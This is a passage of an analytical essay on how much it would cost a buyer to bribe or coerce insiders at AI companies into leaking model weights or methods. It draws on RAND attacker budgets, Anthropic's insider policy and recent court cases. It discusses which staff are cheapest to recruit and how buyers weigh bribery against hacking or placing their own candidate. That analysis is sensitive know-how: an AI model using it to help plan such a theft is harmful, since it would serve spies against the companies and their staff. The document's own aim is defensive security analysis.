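An employer can reduce K even if it can do nothing about the original threat. Suppose an employee on $3.1 million a year would pay $4 million to end a threat to her mother. She also expects that reporting it would cost her $3.2 million in shares and promotions, because the company would take her off sensitive work or find a reason to dismiss her. If she sees no safe way to refuse without reporting, K is $7.2 million and her price is zero. If the company convinced her that reporting would cost her nothing, her price would rise to $4 million.

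A company could back up that promise by moving her, on the same pay, to work the buyer doesn't want, which would also remove most of the reason for threatening her again. It could pay for a lawyer and help her relatives emigrate, if their government allows it. Victims can report threats by foreign governments on an FBI website, but the FBI cannot protect their relatives in China.

Heavier sentences may discourage people from spying, but they also make it more dangerous for an insider who has already taken money to confess. Prosecutors could offer a lighter punishment to people who come forward early, which would make stopping less frightening than carrying on, though some people might then start spying in the belief that they could confess later. Such bargains seem to be rare. Only three of the 209 people in Herbig's data received immunity from prosecution, and none of the three began spying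 after 1989.

Suspicion of a whole nationality could increase K. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in the American security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that other countries responded to Article 7 by scrutinising all Chinese citizens. Carlsson also warns that awareness of the pressure on Chinese employees abroad may damage trust in them. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

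An engineer from China who expects colleagues to suspect her of spying has a good reason to keep quiet about a threat, because mentioning it might seem to confirm their suspicion. This is an inference from her incentives, and it is hard to say how many people have kept quiet for this reason. A company can avoid part of the problem by giving every employee the same way to report threats, whether they are threatened through a brother in Shanghai or blackmailed over an affair.

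## The view that researchers' pay is the wrong number

Pay, belief and fear all affect how hard it is to recruit a particular researcher, but a buyer may not need to bribe a researcher. Someone on ordinary pay may have the same access, or a rival may be able to hire the researcher openly. A state may also be rich enough that a researcher's price hardly matters. If so, an AI company that pays researchers more to protect its secrets is spending money in the wrong place.

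### The cheapest person with enough access

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, doubts that any AI company can safely trust fifty people with them. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), he said that no head of an AI company could name fifty employees and be 98 per cent sure of each. Even if one could, the chance that all fifty would stay honest would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

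By Nevo's figures, if ten people had access instead of fifty, the chance of a leak would fall to 18 per cent with no change in anyone's pay. To get the same result with fifty people, the company would have to be 99.6 per cent sure that each of them would not leak.

Nevo chose 98 per cent for the sake of argument, and the espionage record suggests that people are more honest than that. Investigators arrested 20 spies in 1984 and 1985. Even if a hundred others escaped for each one arrested, no more than about one in a thousand of the people with access was spying. At that rate, a group of fifty would have a 5 per cent chance of including a spy. But few of the people with access could reach anything worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so buyers would presumably try much harder with fifty people who could copy a leading model.

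Nevo's calculation treats all fifty alike, but a buyer would look for whoever would accept the least money. That could be a supplier's guard, cleaner or support agent. Under the formula that assumes everybody fears prison equally, someone earning $45,000 a year would want about $1.4 million, and a researcher earning $3.1 million would want about $9 million. If extra money matters less to richer people, those figures become about $350,000 and $24 million. Doubling the researchers' pay would not change the lower figure in either case.

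The lower figure matters only if the cheaper person can reach something worth buying, as the support agents could at Coinbase. Sometimes being in the building is enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite attackers who posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to plant devices that recorded what staff typed. They also point out that a glimpse of a screen can reveal some AI methods. But where a company guards its weights well, the few people who could copy them are probably well-paid engineers, so even the cheapest person with enough access may be expensive.

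Experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* thought bribery was more likely to succeed than an attack through a supplier. Against an average technology company with basic security, they estimated that criminal groups had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success through bribery and similar persuasion, and a 20 to 40 per cent chance through vendors with access to information. For ordinary state operations, the figures were 60 to 80 per cent and 40 to 60 per cent. These are rough averages of opinions, and the experts disagreed more about human spying and suppliers than about ordinary hacking.

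### What Anthropic has promised about insiders

Anthropic's security commitments distinguish between insiders by their access, not their pay. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the original policy, first published in 2023, was that the company would introduce stricter safeguards, for example against the theft of weights, once a model passed certain capability levels. One set of these safeguards is the ASL-3 Security Standard.

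On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it for a limited time. The only employees Anthropic still promised to guard against were therefore those who would have to break into those systems.

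The people the standard did not cover were the ones useful to a buyer who wanted model weights. Anthropic may have reasoned that they were few, well known to the company and hard to stop, and that the models of the time did not justify trying. The change also excluded from the standard anyone a foreign state had bribed or threatened, whatever their job.

A separate part of the policy, on suppliers, required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's computers, where the safeguards might differ. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their data centres, and the policy did not make clear whether their engineers counted as insiders. If they did, the exclusion covered many people whom Anthropic did not choose or pay.

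Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, ASL-3 protections still apply across the company's models and must now cover insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. It names RAND's fourth security level, which is supposed to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies.

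But a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. thezvi objects that a company should try to do at least what it wants everyone else to do. Buyers can also choose among companies, so a rival that ignored the recommendation might become the easier target.

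### Hiring the researcher openly

A company that wants to know how its rival trains models can hire someone who helped to train them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. The new employer can lawfully use the person's skill and experience but not the old employer's trade secrets, even ones the person has memorised, though a court may struggle to separate the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who added former employees to RAND's 2024 list of routes for theft, warn that these people may not realise that something they know is a secret.

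Most people who change jobs do nothing wrong, but what their new employers pay shows how much a buyer can spend legally and openly. In 2025, Google recruited several executives from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in a $2.4 billion deal that also included a licence to some of Windsurf's technology (Mint, 2026). The deal cost more than 300 times what the KGB paid Ames, adjusted for inflation.

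Chinese companies also compete for these researchers. In September 2025 the press reported that the internet company Tencent had hired a researcher from OpenAI with a pay package of up to 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Tencent denied the reports but named him its chief AI scientist that December. Even $14 million would be about a seventh of the $100 million that Meta was said to be offering.

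Governments recruit scientists through talent programmes, which pay them to move to a country or do part of their work there. China's best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Prosecutors in the United States said that the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had a three-year contract under the plan with a university in Wuhan. The contract entitled him to up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. In return, he was to work for the university at least nine months a year, including publishing and applying for patents in its name.

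Joining the plan was not a crime, but in 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying to the US government about it and of tax offences. A judge gave him six months of home confinement in addition to the two days he had already spent in jail. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's campus in Shenzhen. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had also applied to a Chinese talent programme.

Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor programme, Qiming, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Only about one in ten of the American spies in Herbig's data received $100,000 or more, though many were paid when money was worth more. But $700,000 is less than five months' pay for the average OpenAI employee. Lieber's contract was worth around $850,000 a year in 2026 dollars, excluding the laboratory money, which is less than half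 the average OpenAI employee's annual pay. Such terms might attract a professor, but an AI researcher would need another reason to accept them, such as family, patriotism or the chance to run a laboratory.

Saudi Arabia also hopes to attract AI talent from abroad through HUMAIN, a state-backed company it launched in 2025 that develops data centres and AI models. According to a court filing described by Mint, the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly asked him to return to Riyadh and work on an AI project. The engineer allegedly agreed that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, but said he would not leave until his stock vested. Mint stresses that the job approach does not by itself establish that Saudi Arabia had any part in placing the device.

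If prosecutors have quoted the messages correctly, unvested shares delayed a lawful departure. This makes researchers' pay the right number for a buyer who hires openly, because a new employer has to match the salary and usually has to make up for the shares the recruit gives up, which at Anthropic average about $25 million per employee. Someone who takes a bribe keeps the job and the shares, so the buyer only has to pay enough to make up for the risk and overcome the person's scruples.

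Hiring a researcher also can't provide everything that bribing one can. A new recruit can't lawfully bring the weights, the code or the training data, and can't report what the old team discovers after they leave. The knowledge they do bring goes out of date. Google DeepMind reportedly makes some of its British staff wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. At the average pace from 2012 to 2023, better methods would cut the computing needed for a given result by almost two-thirds in a year.

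But a recruit, unlike a stolen document, can adapt a method to the new employer's machines, correct mistakes and invent the next method. A good job offer may therefore be a better way to buy training know-how than a bribe, and a company or country short of chips has the most to gain from hiring this way. A buyer who wants a finished model today still needs an insider or a hacker.

### What a state can afford

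RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. A revision that June only corrected formatting, added acknowledgements and made one addition to an appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the budgets unchanged in 2026. The table shows these budgets beside the chance of success through "bribes and cooperation", which RAND uses to include persuading people with a grievance or a cause.

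| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Chance of success through bribes and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | one person, several days | up to $1,000 | up to 20% |
| Professional opportunists | one person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | up to 20% |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months | up to $1 million | 60–80% |
| Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | 60–80% |
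| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion | over 80% |

A state could afford any plausible price for a top-priority operation. With $1 billion, it could pay about forty researchers $24 million each, and it needs only one or two. Even a poor state can find the money for something it wants badly. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so a $24 million bribe would take 3 to 6 per cent of that.

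A standard operation has much less to spend, at $10 million. The $9 million price for a researcher who earns $3.1 million a year would take nine-tenths of that, and the operation could not come close to affording $24 million. If the budget also has to cover wages for the hundred people, paying them just $100,000 each would leave nothing for a bribe. Leading states can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, so high pay could still protect a company against most state operations. It would also price out a crime syndicate with $1 million, unless the criminals could pay from the proceeds, as they proposed to the BBC's reporter.

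The budgets cover whole operations, and nobody has tested them against actual bribes. In today's money, Ames's first $50,000 would be 1.5 per cent of a standard operation's budget, and Hanssen's six years of KGB payments would be 15 per cent. But the FBI's reported payment for the file on Hanssen would exceed the whole budget.

RAND's estimates suggest that money is not the main constraint. A standard state operation has ten times the budget of a crime syndicate, yet its estimated chance of success through bribery is in the same band. The bands are wide enough to hide a real difference, and they apply to an average technology company, not one that guards against insiders. But RAND also explains why a large payment may be unnecessary. A buyer can conceal its identity and purpose, so the insider may think the work is legitimate or serves a cause they share. In the formula, this lowers both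 the insider's distaste for betrayal and their estimate of the risk, which can greatly reduce the price at any salary.

A state that can afford a bribe may still not offer one, since it will compare the price with other ways of getting the same thing. RAND's experts gave both classes of state attacker a better than 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what someone might estimate such a flaw in a web browser to cost. A state that could get the weights that way would have no reason to pay a researcher $9 million. High salaries might therefore push buyers from bribery to hacking without making the weights any safer.

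A state can also place its own candidate in the company. The experts thought this very unlikely to work for criminals, but gave it a 40 to 60 per cent chance in a standard state operation and over 80 per cent in a top-priority one. RAND notes that training someone is expensive, though a state can prepare people long before it picks a target, because many employers look for similar qualities. The AI company would pay the spy's salary and shares, so a higher salary would make the job more attractive to the candidate at no cost to the state.

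### When one insider is not enough

All these prices assume that one person can deliver the secret. An AI company can split access so that nobody can copy the weights or open a sensitive file alone. A buyer then has to recruit several people instead of only the lowest-paid person with access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such a rule for the most sensitive methods in the fourth of their five security levels.

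When access is split among several employees, the total payment needed to recruit them grows faster than their number. Suppose that copying the weights takes three employees, each on $3.1 million a year. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and anyone who is caught names the others. Each therefore has about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of being caught or named. At that risk each would want about $34 million, compared with $9 million at a 20 per cent risk, so the total would be $103 million.

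The same rule protects a company whose staff earn much less. With the same risks, three people on $70,000 would want about $5.4 million each, or about $16 million in total. That is more than one researcher on $3.1 million would want, and more than the whole budget of a standard state operation. If none of the three knew about the others, the price would fall back to about $1.4 million each, but the buyer would still have to approach all three without anyone raising the alarm.

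Approaching staff without being reported may be the hardest part. If each person approached has a 0.3 chance of reporting it, the chance that none of three does is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The 0.3 is only an illustration. The Tesla employee and the BBC's reporter both told their employers, but nobody knows how many people refuse without reporting it. The calculation also assumes that the three decide independently, but colleagues who trust one another might all report or all stay silent.

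Some people who don't report an approach will still refuse it. Suppose that one person in ten accepts, three in ten report the approach and the rest refuse without reporting it. A buyer who keeps approaching people has a one in four chance of finding someone who accepts before anyone reports. For a buyer who needs to fill three separate roles, the chance of doing so before anyone reports is one in 64, or less than 2 per cent. Offering more money would improve the odds only if it persuaded some of the people who would refuse or report to accept instead.

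Bribes may then be the smaller part of the cost. Suppose exposure would cost the buyer the equivalent of $50 million through arrests, lost intelligence officers and diplomatic trouble. With a 66 per cent chance that at least one of three people reports, the expected loss is about $33 million, compared with roughly $4 million in bribes for three people who earn $70,000 a year. The buyer would also pay the bribes only if the plan got that far. A state that can threaten to retaliate, or that does not mind embarrassment, may put a much lower figure on exposure.

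A company can also encourage more people to report approaches, which may be cheaper than raising pay. If six people in ten reported an approach instead of three, the chance that none of three people approached would report it would fall from 34 per cent to 6 per cent. Contractors and suppliers' staff need the same means of reporting as employees, since a guard who fears losing a shift may be less willing to report an approach than a researcher.

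Splitting access works much better for weights than for methods, because no rule about shared access can stop a researcher from explaining an idea that fits into a few sentences. To protect methods, a company has to limit how much each person knows. At their highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let nobody work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. They admit that this is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted broadly agreed that strong protection was necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth the lost productivity.

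## What the known cases at AI companies show

No public case seems to involve an employee of a leading AI company who took a bribe for its secrets. The cases that have reached court concern people accused of copying files or recording meetings. Where a prospective reward has been identified, it was a start-up or a job at a rival. These cases help to test the four views because court records include some defendants' pay, plans and private messages. Only one case has led to a criminal conviction, and both sides are appealing against parts of it.

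### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train a single AI model. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered his trial, describes him as mid-level. Nobody has published what Google paid him.

Within about a year he was looking for another job. From August 2020 he exchanged messages with a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies there. One thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another worried that someone used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt to other systems. These companies could have hired him openly but did not, so a rival may value an engineer's knowledge much less than the employer does.

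In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. They spoke in May, and prosecutors say Ding began copying Google's files to a personal account that month. In June Yuan offered him in writing about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock, according to the indictment described in DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets*. It is hard to treat the salary as a payment for files, because the copying began about three weeks before the written offer and prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to Yuan or anyone else.

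In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about an internal Google library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what a person knows after leaving the job. He was nearly right, but the law also protects trade secrets that people have memorised, and Ding still worked at Google.

The Rongshu salary was about $178,000 a year. A mid-level engineer at Google probably earned more than that in salary and shares, so the new job would have been a pay cut. Ding can hardly have collected more than about seven months' pay, or roughly $100,000, because he was due to start in the autumn of 2022 and resigned in late April 2023. SFist's report that he drew the salary for about a year and a half therefore looks wrong.

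Owning part of a company could have brought Ding far more. According to the US Department of Justice, potential investors heard that he held 20 per cent of Rongshu's stock. Three well-known investment firms declined to invest, one because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained. Ding then left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build large computing systems for AI.

That autumn he joined a start-up programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that normally pays $300,000 for 7 per cent of each company it accepts. On those terms Zhisuan was worth about $4.3 million. If Ding owned the rest of the company, his share would have been worth about $4 million on paper, more than twenty times the yearly salary Rongshu had offered. Ding also wrote that a state-owned group in Shanghai would add 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if MiraclePlus's founder took part.

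It is unclear whether any of this money arrived. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the US State Department's claim that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus on 20 November 2023, less than six weeks before Google locked him out, so the firm may have agreed to invest but never paid.

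In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, over more than 2,000 pages of Google's secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence of that, but the theft convictions stand.

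Much of the evidence of Ding's loyalty to China dates from after the copying, which ran from May 2022 to the spring of 2023. Around December 2023 he applied to a Shanghai district's talent programme. He wrote that he planned to build a platform there for training large models, "helping China to develop world class compute infrastructure capability". Prosecutors argued that he had intended to work with Chinese state bodies from the start. Chhabria doubted that Ding's conduct in September or October could prove what he had intended in April, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

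Anyone applying for government money has a reason to sound patriotic, so Ding's application is weak evidence of what he believed, even in December 2023. The evidence that he was ambitious is stronger. A prosecutor told the jury that he "wanted more in his career than what he had", and prosecutors alleged that he posed as a Google vice-president to give himself a reference for MiraclePlus. His lawyers agreed that he wanted to start a company, which they called a common path in Silicon Valley.

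Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, as saying that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors replied that a demonstration video Ding gave MiraclePlus showed Google's technology. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents at issue, so the value of what Ding took is also in dispute.

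On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge also ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, although Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. The restitution alone is nearly twice the most he is likely to have earned from Rongshu. His lawyers said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States.

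Light sentences lower the price of a bribe most, in percentage terms, for people on ordinary pay. The earlier examples assumed that an insider would pay $5 million to avoid prison, but staff who have read about Ding might pay only $1 million. If so, at a 20 per cent chance of capture, the smallest bribe that someone on $70,000 would accept falls by 70 per cent, from about $1.4 million to $425,000. For someone on $3.1 million, it falls by about 11 per cent, from $9 million to $8 million.

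Ding also had some reason to think he would get away with it. Early in December 2023 a Google investigator questioned him about some uploads, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. About three weeks later someone told Google about his presentation to investors in Beijing. If he had been less eager for publicity, Google might not have found out before he left. However high his pay was, the threat of losing it was a weak deterrent while the risk of discovery seemed small.

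The US government also punished the firms around Ding. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, which may freeze their assets and restrict their banking. MiraclePlus may not have paid for a stake in Zhisuan, but if it did, the sanctions could cost it far more than $300,000.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

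### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had previously worked at Meta. Prosecutors disclosed his pay in a court filing. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives it as $385,000 a year, plus a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined. If the grant vests evenly over four years, it adds $550,000 a year and brings his total to about $935,000, roughly half the OpenAI average.

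The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that a Saudi national hid a recorder in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026, although he had no authority to take part in meetings there. OpenAI's staff found the device two days later. The authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, other people's conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison.

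Prosecutors appear not to have alleged that anyone paid him. They do say that when a Saudi royal wanted him to come home, he told the royal he would not leave until his stock vested. By October 2026 he had been at OpenAI for fifteen months. If his grant vested evenly over four years, a little under a third of it would have vested by then, and leaving would have meant giving up about $1.5 million in unvested stock, at the grant's original value.

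The shares may have kept Alfozan at OpenAI, as intended, but vesting rewards employees for staying, whatever they do while there. An employee who already plans to leave for another country but waits two more years for shares to vest keeps access to the company's offices and systems during that time. This is true even if Alfozan is innocent.

The messages are also hard to reconcile with his travel plans. He was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby on one-way tickets three days after his arrest, when most of his grant had probably not vested. He may have decided to give up the unvested part. He may also have been going home for the two months' parental leave he had arranged to begin in October, in which case he would still have been an OpenAI employee.

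Prosecutors also say he was in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications minister and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. His wife and son flew out the day after the arrest on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had bought. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* reports that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says he had more than 160 hours of recordings. Some of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets", according to the prosecution filing described in Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

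Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive, and say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. His contacts also have a plausible innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a pioneer, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted, so he would naturally know officials and take an interest in their visits. Cybernews notes that the October filing did not specify whether the royal had told him to plant a recorder or take anything. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

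In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused him bail in October as a flight risk, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan must put up $500,000, with three friends guaranteeing the rest, and must wear an ankle monitor and keep to a curfew.

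At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible, because someone can have an employer's secrets without having stolen them. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

A person in Alfozan's financial position should be expensive to bribe. Under the formula's usual assumptions of no scruples and a 20 per cent chance of capture, someone earning $935,000 a year would want about $3.6 million. But prosecutors allege an offence with no payment. That could mean that he was not helping anyone, as his lawyers say, or that he acted from loyalty or in the hope of a good post in Riyadh. The public evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, and the charge does not depend on it.

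High pay gives insiders more to lose, which could make them careful, but it may also help them flee with some of their money. Prosecutors in this case argued that Alfozan's money and connections made him more likely to flee. The formula assumes that an insider who is caught goes to prison, but someone with savings and powerful friends abroad may expect to leave in time, as the Twitter engineer Ali Alzabarah did.

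### A share sale at xAI and an indicted family

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who worked on its Grok models. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at a competitor. OpenAI has denied any interest in other companies' secrets.

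If xAI's figure is right, Li had received slightly more from a lawful sale of shares than the KGB paid Ames over nine years, adjusted for inflation. People leaving a private company often sell shares when they can, so a sale before a resignation isn't suspicious in itself. But after the sale, Li could no longer lose the $7 million by being fired, which by the earlier calculation lowers the reservation price by $1.75 million. xAI's lawsuit put some of that money back at risk.

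xAI's account of Li's conduct includes no bribe. His prospective reward was a new and possibly better job, which OpenAI could lawfully offer him. A competitor that wants only the engineer may still hire someone who has brought files from their previous employer.

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted the former Google hardware engineer Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor. Prosecutors allege that the three, all engineers, took secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and that some of the material went to Iran. The charges are unproven, and prosecutors named no buyer or payment when they announced the case. The case concerns phone chips rather than AI models, and is relevant mostly because Google develops both.

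Splitting access among several people protects a secret less if those people are related. In the earlier example, there was a 34 per cent chance that none of three strangers would report an approach. If the three were relatives who would report one another only one time in twenty, that chance would rise to 86 per cent. Higher salaries would probably do little to make someone report a sister or a husband. Rules that stop relatives from holding complementary parts of a secret might help, but they would not cover relatives at other companies, as in the Ghandali case.

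### The four views and these cases

| Case | Legal position | Payment for secrets | Apparent effect of pay | Motive with some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, espionage counts dismissed, appeals pending | None shown | Did not deter him | Ambition to run a company |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged, pleaded not guilty | None alleged | Unvested shares delayed his departure, according to prosecutors | Disputed: curiosity or loyalty |
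| Li, xAI | Sued by his former employer | None alleged | Had already sold shares, according to xAI | Move to a rival |
| Ghandali and relatives, Google | Indicted, unproven | None alleged | Unknown | Unknown |

Nobody in the table is known to have named a price, so these four cases cannot show whether high pay raises the price. They do show that people with high incomes can end up in court. Alfozan was earning nearly a million dollars a year, and Li had sold shares worth several times that. But the cases cannot show whether high pay deterred any of their thousands of colleagues who have never been accused.

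Ding's case comes closest to showing that pay made no difference, because he risked a good job for the chance to found a company. But he stayed at Google for about a year and a half after accepting Rongshu's offer, perhaps because he needed the salary, wanted the access or was unsure that the start-up would work. The trial reports don't make the reason clear.

The dispute over Ding's loyalties is a reason to be cautious about counts of motives in espionage databases. A researcher classifying his case in February 2026 could have listed him among people with divided loyalties, because a jury had found that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. By September the judge had overturned that finding, though an appeal court may restore it. Most of the spies in Herbig's data were classified on evidence that was never contested this thoroughly.

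None of the four cases includes a reported threat. That is some evidence that no threats were made, because defendants have good reason to mention them, although a defendant whose relatives were still in danger might be afraid to. Prosecutors describe the pressure on Alfozan as encouragement and an appeal to his country's needs.

These cases give some support to the view that researchers' pay is the wrong number to compare with the cost of recruiting an insider. Ding was a mid-level engineer, not one of the highly paid stars. The recorder at OpenAI required someone with access to a meeting room, who didn't need to understand the research discussed there. Many people at a company have that access, including some on modest wages. Li is a partial exception, since he worked on the models themselves and his shares had made him rich.

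Bribery could be common in insider thefts at AI companies even though none of the four cases involved it. If half of all such thefts involved a bribe, four cases picked at random would include no bribe about 6 per cent of the time. If a quarter did, that would happen about 32 per cent of the time.

These four cases are not a random sample either. Google learned about Ding because he advertised his company, and OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check. An insider who kept quiet, took a monthly fee and passed on what colleagues said at lunch would leave much less evidence. Testing whether pay deters theft would require knowing what others with the same access earned, how many of them a buyer approached and how many refused. No AI company seems to have published any of those numbers.
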